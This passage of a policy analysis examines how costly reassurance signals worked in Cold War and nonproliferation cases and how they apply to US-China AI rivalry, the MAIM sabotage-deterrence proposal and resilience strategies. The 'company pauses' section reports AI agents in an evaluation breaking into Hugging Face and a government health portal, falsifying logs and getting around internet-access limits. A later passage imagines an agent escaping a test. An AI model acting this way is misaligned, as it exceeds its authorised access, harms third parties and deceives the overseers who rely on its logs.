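Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more to reassure a rival than any other Cold War leader. Under a treaty signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 medium- and shorter-range missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, and let American inspectors watch. A year later, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 50,000 of them, with 5,000 tanks, from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks. Kydd treats Gorbachev's policy as a leading example of reassurance through costly signals.

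American leaders responded to Gorbachev in different ways. Reagan said in Moscow in May 1988 that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. Brent Scowcroft, who became George H. W. Bush's national security adviser the following January, suspected that Gorbachev was trying to divide NATO, and the new administration spent months reviewing its policy. Scholars dispute what led to the eventual agreement. Richard Bitzinger asked in a 1994 article whether arms control had succeeded because of Gorbachev's unilateral steps or in spite of them. Others give more weight to Soviet economic decline.

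Some safety practices did change. In 1987, the two governments agreed to open a centre in each capital to exchange messages about nuclear risks, and in 1988 they agreed to notify each other before launching long-range missiles. In September 1991, Bush took American bombers off alert, along with older missiles already due for retirement. Gorbachev took similar steps eight days later. This is probably the clearest case of two nuclear rivals becoming more cautious together. But a failed coup in Moscow that August had also made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet weapons. He was less afraid of a Soviet attack and more afraid of an accident or theft, so the case cannot show that reassurance alone was enough.

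Washington and Moscow kept much of what they had built under the threat of a surprise attack, even after that threat had passed. The National Security Archive notes that the end of the Cold War did not change the quick-launch status of the Minuteman force. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still spending heavily to modernise Perimeter. In 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse* (Feiveson, 2000) reports that the missiles kept their wartime targets in computer memory. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) estimated that each country still had about 1,000 warheads that it could launch with about 15 minutes' warning, even though neither expected the other to attack.

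Practice mostly stayed the same even after beliefs about the threat had changed, which is a serious problem for the last step in the argument that reassurance leads to caution. As a candidate, George W. Bush called keeping so many weapons on high alert an unacceptable risk, and Barack Obama later asked for less reliance on quick launch. Neither changed the posture, perhaps to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon. A government that drops safeguards out of fear may not restore them when the fear goes, because by then its officers have trained and planned around the new system.

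### Renouncing biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

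Nixon's decision was a weak signal for two reasons. The United States had nuclear weapons and did not much need biological ones, so an aggressive American government might have made the same announcement. The treaty also had no inspections. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed that the Americans had hidden their work better. He says he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited the former American sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that the American programme existed.

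Washington may have undermined its own attempt to reassure Moscow. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to persuade Moscow that the United States still had a secret biological programme. Historians do not know how much this affected Soviet decisions, and Soviet officials who wanted a larger programme also had other reasons. A promise about AI could fail in the same way if one American agency exaggerated its capabilities to frighten Beijing while diplomats tried to reassure it.

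Safety did not improve either. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Alibek attributes the leak to a worker who removed a clogged filter and a later shift that started the machinery without replacing it. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Because the programme violated a treaty, the government could not report the accident honestly without revealing the violation. A government running a secret AI project in breach of an agreement would have the same motive to hide the project's failures.

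### Libya and Iran

The most direct tests of reassurance about regime security have involved states much weaker than the United States. In December 2003, Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British negotiators indicated that they wanted to change his policies and would leave his government in place, and Washington later lifted most of its sanctions. Qaddafi evidently believed them enough to let American aircraft and ships remove his nuclear equipment, although he hid some chemical munitions.

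The promise lasted less than eight years. When Libyans rebelled in 2011, NATO bombed Qaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him that October. The uprising began at home, his nuclear programme had been far from producing a bomb, and NATO's stated purpose was to protect civilians. Other rulers nonetheless blamed his fall on disarmament. North Korea's government said the disarmament deal was meant to make Libya defenceless before an attack, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for handing his nuclear equipment to the West. Both had political reasons to say so. Still, any American official who promises Beijing that the United States will not use AI to overthrow the Party will have to explain what happened in Libya.

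Iran took a more cautious route. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepted close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States could easily reverse its side of the bargain. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Survey researchers asked whether Americans would believe Iran, but Iran misjudged how long an American promise would last. Khamenei said that year that he had been wrong to permit the talks.

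Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in steps. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites while Washington and Tehran were holding new negotiations. Iran suspended cooperation with the UN's nuclear inspectors the following month, and UN sanctions returned in September. At the end of 2025, the inspectors still could not confirm the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

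The deal did briefly affect safety in the narrower sense. It provided for help with reactor safety, and the European Union began small projects with Iran's nuclear regulator, including work on the safety of the Bushehr power plant, but Iran did not join the main international convention on reactor safety. The larger gain was that outsiders could see what Iran was doing, and most of that gain disappeared after the United States broke its side of the deal. An unreliable promise can therefore leave both sides worse informed than before, and a government that has been harmed by trusting one will want much more than a promise the next time.

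### Which cases people remember

Historians and diplomats tend to retell the cases that make good stories. Kennedy's speech led to a treaty within two months, so writers cite it often. Eisenhower's 1955 proposal to let American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory gets less attention, because the Soviet Union rejected it within two weeks. CNA included it in a study that examined both failures and successes for factors that contribute to each. Even a balanced list of famous cases would omit gestures too small for the rival to notice, and occasions when frightened officials kept a safeguard and nothing happened.

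Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's article in *Article Review 1024*, observes that many of the best-known Cold War anecdotes are inaccurate. Khrushchev, for instance, probably never banged his shoe on the table at the United Nations. Soviet nuclear strategy also remains largely undocumented, whereas the United States has declassified many of its arguments about launching on warning. Claims about what Moscow believed therefore often depend on a few memoirs and interviews.

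These biases probably make both the successes and the failures of reassurance look more dramatic than they usually are. They affect the finding about launch postures less, because it rests on how two large missile forces operated for decades, not on anyone's account of a single crisis.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

Governments owned the missiles in all the nuclear cases. When Bush ordered the bombers off alert, they came off alert the same day. A president who wanted to reassure Beijing by slowing AI development would have to persuade or compel several private companies, each worried about the others. But private ownership removes one obstacle, since companies already talk to foreign scientists and customers in ways that weapons laboratories could not.

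Progress in AI is also easier to hide than missiles were. American satellites could count Soviet silos, and inspectors could confirm that a missile had been destroyed by watching workers cut it up. Deleting an AI model proves little, because its owner may have kept a copy. The biological weapons case is therefore probably a better guide to AI than the missile treaties. Biological research could be hidden in ordinary-looking laboratories, much as an AI project can be hidden in an ordinary data centre, and an announcement that nobody could check did not reassure its intended audience.

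Trust grew slowly in the late Cold War compared with the pace of AI development. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and the bombers stood down six and a half years later. Chinese AI models trail American ones by about seven months. If trust between Washington and Beijing grew at the late Cold War's pace, companies would release many generations of new models before either government felt safe enough to slow down. Each Cold War rival could also risk misjudging the other because it kept enough nuclear weapons to retaliate if the other cheated. If a government expects AI to take away its ability to retaliate, trusting its rival would carry a risk that Gorbachev did not face.

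## What Washington and Beijing have signalled about AI

American and Chinese leaders have offered each other reassurance since 2021, first about political systems and later about AI. Most of these offers were statements, and most came within weeks of an action that suggested the opposite.

### Biden's promise and the chip controls

Joe Biden made the most direct American promise about the Communist Party's survival. According to China's summaries of his talks with Xi Jinping in November 2021, March 2022 and November 2022, he said the United States did not seek to change China's system. His secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said much the same in a public speech in May 2022.

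The promise was weak evidence of American intentions because making it carried very little political risk. It did not mention AI or covert influence, and the White House left it out of its own summary of the November 2022 meeting, although the summary did record Biden's concerns about Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong. Defending the promise to American voters would have carried some political risk, but the White House left China to publish it. Xi told Biden in March 2022 that he took such remarks very seriously, but he blamed the poor state of relations partly on Americans who had not acted on them.

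In September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, Washington restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making them. Biden repeated his promise to Xi about five weeks after that. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of trying to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". American officials cited both China's military and its human rights abuses to justify the controls, so part of their complaint was about how the Party governs at home.

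The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay highly critical of the controls, puts the damage to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if that figure is too high, American companies lost a large market. Beijing therefore had good reason to pay more attention to the threatening signal, which cost American companies money, than to the reassuring one, which was free. The controls were still ambiguous evidence of American aims, because a restrained government that feared China's military use of AI might also have imposed them.

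The record is mixed on the Cairo Review's argument that the controls also blocked an international safety regime, which could not work without China. China took part in Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, and Chinese and American officials held their first talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. But the Chinese delegation used the Geneva talks to protest against American restrictions, and the two sides did not hold a second round under Biden.

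On 17 October 2023, the United States extended its controls to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the earlier limits. The next day, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China opposed using AI for "intervening in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order". This is probably the closest either government has come to a public rule against AI-powered subversion. But China gave up nothing by making this promise, and Americans had grounds to doubt it. In 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI both reported that Chinese influence campaigns were using AI.

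### Human control of nuclear weapons

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary of the meeting included the same point. The statement addressed the risk of accidents. Automated launch endangers the government that adopts it, so an aggressive state would have much the same reason as a restrained one to rule it out.

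The United States did not have to change its nuclear policy to agree, because that policy had required human involvement since 2022. China's position was less well known, so Washington may have learned something from its agreement. But the statement included no way to check what either side did, and neither government announced a new procedure to carry it out.

At the same meeting, Xi listed four red lines for the United States, one of which was China's "path and system". He was asking for reassurance about the Party's rule, which the nuclear statement did not provide.

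### Calls to win the race

Three days after Lima, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission could not commit the government to anything, but its advice was public, and Chinese officials could easily have found it.

American company leaders had already begun to describe AI as a contest between political systems. In July 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that either democracies or authoritarian governments would shape the technology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called for democracies to have military superiority. He also imagined an AI in everyone's pocket that dictators could not block, with the skills of an activist who had helped bring down Serbia's Slobodan Milošević. He wrote that it could put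 "a wind at the backs of dissidents and reformers".

The idea, which many readers would find admirable, is very close to what the Party has feared since the colour revolutions. Amodei was not speaking for the government, but he heads a leading American AI company. If Chinese officials see such companies as extensions of the state, as military researchers did after AlphaGo, a president's promise would have to reassure them despite passages like this one in his essay. Amodei had also warned in 2017, according to the Cairo Review, that US-China competition could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

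On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked a Biden order that had required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. Three days later he set out a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". At an AI summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Unlike China, the United States did not sign the summit's declaration.

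The repeal is the clearest case in this period of the United States dropping a safety requirement while its leaders talked about winning. Fear of China was at most one cause. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform because, it said, the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

### The plans of July 2025

In the AI plan it published on 23 July 2025, the White House called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set rules for AI. The plan also supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so its drafters treated safety as compatible with winning.

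Three days later, China published a plan for the global governance of AI that called for risk testing and shared safety standards. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The offer was friendlier than the American plan, but it was not a costly signal. China stood to gain influence from the organisation, which it hoped to host in Shanghai, so an ambitious Chinese government would have made the same offer.

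The American plan did lead to more safety testing of Chinese models. It directed CAISI to evaluate them, including how closely they followed the Chinese Communist Party's views, and CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek that September.

### When chip sales are meant to be friendly

Easing the chip controls could reassure Beijing that it would not be cut off from technology. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In July it allowed the sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

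His explanation spoiled any reassuring effect. At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to question it about alleged security risks in the H20, and they later discouraged companies from buying it. In December, Trump went further and allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, AsiaOne reported. He thought China was trying to develop its own chips and was probably many years behind.

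These sales reduced the United States' advantage in computing power, but Beijing could still see them as a trap, because relying on American chips would create another chokepoint. To be reassuring, a concession on chips would have to be hard to reverse, and Washington had already reversed its H20 policy within three months.

In its National Security Strategy of late 2025, the administration also said it wanted good relations with other nations "without imposing on them democratic or other social change". Because it appeared in an official text, this promise was more public than Biden's assurance, though less specific to China. In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and China condemned the operation. The seizure made a general promise to leave foreign governments alone harder to believe, though it is weak evidence of what Washington would risk against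 China, which, unlike Venezuela, has nuclear weapons.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two countries agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". An essay from Fudan University welcomed the meeting for bringing AI into a more practical strategic dialogue.

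Bessent announced from Beijing that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". That explanation made the offer easier to defend at home, but it may have suggested to a Chinese official that American cooperation depended on China staying behind, and that the talks could end if China caught up.

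American analysts were also sceptical of Xi's motives. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets his emphasis on strategic stability as an attempt to buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. China could have these aims out of either fear or ambition.

Bessent's language became more alarming over the summer. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said at a Breitbart event that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports his claim that there would be "no day after tomorrow". Less than two weeks later, he was negotiating with Chinese officials over a channel for AI accidents. He may well have meant both messages, since a government can fear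 losing a race and also fear an accident in it. But a rival who believed his warnings about losing would expect American caution to end as soon as it threatened America's lead.

### The company pauses

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

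The companies responded with precautions. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended some of its riskier training and testing. In late September, OpenAI paused most training and tool-using work on its most capable models after another agent got around limits on its internet access.

These pauses were costly signals of caution, showing that American developers took a loss of control seriously enough to delay their own products. Like rules on AI testing, they were much weaker signals of peaceful intent, because the companies had not promised to give up their lead or to keep their models from military use. In the same period, Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress, but he also wants democracies to stay well ahead of autocracies.

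A pause could still make China more careful without making it less afraid. If Chinese officials concluded that even the best American laboratories could not reliably contain their AI agents, they might expect accidents of their own. The same news could also increase their fear, since it showed that American AI agents could break into foreign systems. A few officials might see the pause as a chance to catch up.

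Xi's public remarks do not show which of these views Beijing took. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account of their November meeting, he called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention the pauses. He had already told the Politburo in 2018 that AI must be controllable, so the pauses may not have influenced him. A Chinese developer delaying its own model over a similar fault would be stronger evidence.

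### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. In its summary of the visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue's stated purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The two sides were to hold the next exchange by November. They also agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

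China's statement called the same arrangement the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Beijing presented it as a way to develop AI as well as make it safer, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The American text also mentions benefits, but Washington set firm limits on what the talks could become. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

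The channel was a response to accidents and to attacks by outsiders. Before the summit, Bessent had said it might cover AI agents that nobody controlled and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). An American campaign to turn the Chinese public against the Party would be neither, and Washington would be very unlikely to report one through the channel.

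The White House did not say what counts as an incident or which agencies would run the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In interviews with VOA, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

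Triolo also explained why a telephone line would not be enough. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The reporting requirement would be a useful safety precaution even if the line were never used. Neither government announced such a requirement at the summit.

If the channel works, its main value may be in helping each government tell accidents from attacks. Suppose an American AI agent escaped during a test and damaged a Chinese power company. Beijing could easily mistake this for a deliberate operation. It would need more than a bare claim of innocence, but a prompt warning with technical records might persuade it that the escape was an accident. However, Beijing might also learn from those records how the system worked and where its defences were weak. Triolo expected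 the channel's survival to depend on how well it protected such information.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspected that the September results were close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. In the race models, fear reduces safety most when a country is in that position.

### What happened in November

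On 10 November, Bessent said in a prepared speech that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing models before release and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also warned, The Straits Times reported, that they should have no illusions about their differences. Bessent acknowledged that the countries had different systems, but he did not promise to leave China's alone.

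Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and took effect on the day Trump met Xi, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump had put off even tougher limits, telling reporters that he did not want to "insult China just before you get there". The delay is a weak signal, because a courtesy before a visit is no evidence of what he would do afterwards.

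Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American and Chinese accounts of their talks on AI differ on several points. The American account comes mainly from Bessent's television interview the next day, since the White House had not yet published a summary. The Chinese account comes from the official summary and state media.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
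|---|---|---|
| Human control | A human must be involved in any major military operation | AI must always remain under human control |
| AI chips | Restrictions on remote access are necessary | No mention in the summary of the meeting |
| Basis of the relationship | Fairness and reciprocity (from the May summary) | Respect, fairness and reciprocity |

In Chinese diplomacy, "mutual respect" usually includes respect for each country's political system and path of development. Washington may have left out the word "respect" by accident, but if it did so deliberately, it avoided the part of the phrase that came closest to a promise about the Party's rule.

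Bessent's version of the military agreement goes further than the Lima statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons. Following it could slow down a military that had planned to let AI choose targets by itself. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported more than a week later that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement would also not cover a covert campaign to influence the Chinese public, because this would not be a major military operation and might involve plenty of humans.

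In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. That could be true if the agreement covers only accidents, but a rival deciding how much to fear the American lead would still want to know its purpose.

The leaders exchanged views on AI in Shenzhen, so the November exchange took place in a loose sense, but news reports of the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that officials had held the first meeting of a new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, with a working group to follow. The incident channel seemed less settled than it had in September. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*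 describes an agreement in principle to explore a way of sharing information about serious incidents, but what it would cover and how it would work were still unclear. The meeting produced no new test, reporting rule or delay.

At the wider summit that day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. If that plan included a promise not to use AI against either country's political system, it would be the first shared text to address regime security directly.

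Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and the two men briefly hugged. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, called the meeting their friendliest of the year, but told The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that it would not change America's basic choice to compete with China.

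Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," but Trump had two years left in office. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and Democrats in the next Congress were preparing to press for stricter controls on AI chips.

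## Reassurance compared with sabotage threats, a dominant lead, resilience and a joint halt

By late 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had much reason to rely on the other's promises about AI. A government could instead threaten to sabotage a rival that races, build a lead large enough to leave time for caution, prepare to survive whatever the rival develops, or agree with the rival that neither will race. Supporters defend these strategies mostly as ways to avoid war or defeat, and say less about how each would affect a frightened government's safety tests.

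### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They imagine a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Its rivals are in danger if the state loses control of the system, and also if it keeps control, because it could dominate them. They will therefore try to disable the project, perhaps by corrupting its training runs or, in the extreme case, by destroying its data centres. If every government expects this response, none will dare to bid for dominance. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War.

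This strategy requires very little trust, because Beijing would not have to believe an American promise if it could wreck the data centres behind any attempt at domination. Its supporters also think such threats are likely whether or not anyone recommends them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, governments should concentrate on making the threats stable.

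Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three steps and estimates the chance of each. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give the whole sequence about a 25% chance. The figures are one researcher's judgments, but they show that someone can find each step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

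Being able to make such a threat could calm a frightened government. In the earlier calculation, the government finished its tests only if it put the chance of betrayal at 10% or lower. If its threat would deter half of all betrayals, it could finish testing even if the chance would be 20% without the threat.

However, the threat of sabotage gives the targeted government a new reason to hurry. If the ministers with the half-finished tests faced a 5% chance each month that a rival would sabotage their system, and deploying it would protect it, then completing the remaining four months of tests would carry a 19% chance of losing it. Mazarr points out that a state could prevent an attack by reaching superintelligence before its rival strikes, which makes speed even more attractive.

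Careful testing might also look threatening, because a foreign intelligence service could easily mistake a powerful model that spends six months in a closed laboratory for a secret weapon. A government that wanted to test its models for longer would have to show its rival what the delay was for.

The threat also depends on each side knowing how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that they can know this. Spies can look for chips and data centres, but an advance in algorithms may be much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Progress could also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to interpret, or happen in many laboratories at once. Spying could itself provoke a crisis, because a spy who can monitor a rival's project can also steal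 its methods.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that 1 in 20 large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and that spies flag 90% of those bids and 10% of the other projects. About two-thirds of the flagged projects would be harmless. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips and prepare to attack, when China is only planning a national cloud service.

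Other critics think the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a government knows when someone has attacked it with nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

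Some of these objections have reasonable replies. Delaney observes that NATO countries have never specified exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before they shot it down, yet the uncertainty makes Russia more careful. Sabotage could also start with cyberattacks and minor damage, which would let each side learn the other's limits and leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, and they expect AI to help with verification in the far future. AI Frontiers replies that those tools may arrive too late.

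The replies are better at explaining how a threat might slow a project down than how it would make the project safer. A laboratory that has lost two months of work to sabotage may cut its tests to make up the time.

MAIM's effect on reassurance depends on who is vulnerable. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller mentions that the United States could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack, so that China could punish a betrayal. This would reassure China, but it would be hard to arrange because private companies own the data centres and many of the centres duplicate one another. American preparations to attack Chinese data centres would have the opposite effect, because Beijing could take them as evidence that Washington was planning a war.

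MAIM also needs some reassurance to work. A threat to sabotage any bid for dominance gives Beijing a reason to hold back only if Beijing expects Washington to leave China's other AI projects alone.

### Building a large lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that democracies need a healthy lead to have any margin for error in the volatile period around the arrival of superintelligence. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he adds that only American leadership offers a realistic path to rules that would stop dangerous AI from spreading. The safety argument is that a country two years ahead could spend a year on tests and still finish first, which a country two months ahead could not do.

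The enmity model partly supports him, because the leader's safety level rises with its lead as long as the laggard's enmity stays the same. But if the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.4 while the laggard's enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. A country's lead also may not give its companies more time for safety tests. An American developer two years ahead of China but two weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor may still feel that it has no time to spare.

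Katzke and Futerman describe a further problem for anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. In their view, the United States could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations:

- Its rivals have not understood what superintelligence could do. But the main reason for racing is that they have.
- It can hide its progress. This is unlikely, because a project of that size would show up in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
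- Its rivals think they can win. The race would then have to be close, so nobody would have time for extra safety work.

A large, visible lead therefore endangers the leader's tests if the rival acts on its fear. The rival could also steal the leader's models and wipe out much of the lead.

Katzke and Futerman also warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country and could stage a coup much more easily. That risk makes it harder to reassure Beijing, which would have to trust whoever ended up in charge as well as the government that made the promise.

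Even so, people who favour an American lead have a strong interest in reassurance. Delaney recommends that they invest in commitments that would convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it. He says such a commitment might be honest because the United States could be strong enough to defeat China and still choose not to. A confrontation would take resources away from a booming economy, end profitable trade and perhaps expose American cities to any nuclear weapons that survived. This reason is more reassuring when the American advantage is moderate than when it is so large that the United States could dominate China with almost no losses.

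The same people would also want to harden American data centres and threaten severe retaliation for sabotage. Those steps make sense for a leader that expects an attack, but they would take away China's best protection against false American commitments. The commitments would therefore have to be much stronger to have the same effect.

Racing hard makes a country look threatening, and Mueller warns that restraint may do little to repair its reputation. A government that spends years building a dominant lead and then offers reassurance shortly before superintelligence arrives has probably waited too long.

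### Preparing to ride out the transition

A country that could tolerate finishing second would have much less reason to race recklessly. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States focus on avoiding disaster however the race turns out, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. It would do this by making its AI industry harder to cripple and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy.

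Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, gives reassurance a larger role. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and advance much faster in some fields than others. Even a brilliant system would need time to turn its ideas into power, because scientists would have to validate its discoveries and factories would have to make the products. He therefore worries less about sudden conquest than about a growing number of separate dangers, such as a terrorist with a new pathogen or an AI system that escapes control.

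Under Mazarr's strategy, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and Washington would make this part of its official doctrine. Washington would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare the whole country for attacks and accidents. Mazarr accepts that the promise would not be enough alone, because the two governments trust each other so little. He thinks the nuclear peace of the Cold War came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and he wants to preserve something similar.

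A believable promise not to attack AI projects would immediately remove the 19% risk that the ministers in the example lose their system to sabotage before the tests are finished. It would not address their larger fear of being driven from office, because a rival could use its own AI to do that without attacking their data centres. A government also could not sincerely make this promise while adopting MAIM, which relies on sabotage.

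Resilience could reduce the larger fear without requiring trust. If secure communications and reliable nuclear forces halved what the ministers stood to lose from a rival's success, they would finish their tests at up to a 20% chance of betrayal instead of 10%. But if the preparations also halved the harm from an AI accident, haste would become less dangerous and the threshold would return to 10%. Protection against domination therefore does more to encourage testing than general disaster planning, but disaster planning would still limit the damage if something went wrong.

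Some forms of protection are simple. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, passes on a colleague's suggestion for a world in which AI makes submarines easy to find at sea. The United States, Russia and China could move some of their submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy forces could not hunt them. Fearon also warns that changes to nuclear forces can bring new dangers. A government that protected itself by preparing to launch its missiles faster would repeat a Cold War mistake.

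Each country's own resilience calms it most. Washington cannot build China's defences, but it can share some methods and avoid measures that seem designed to defeat those defences. Most American resilience measures would not alarm Beijing, since Mueller finds that protecting an AI industry usually adds little offensive power. Hardened data centres may be an exception, because they would also protect a project that Beijing believed was a bid for dominance.

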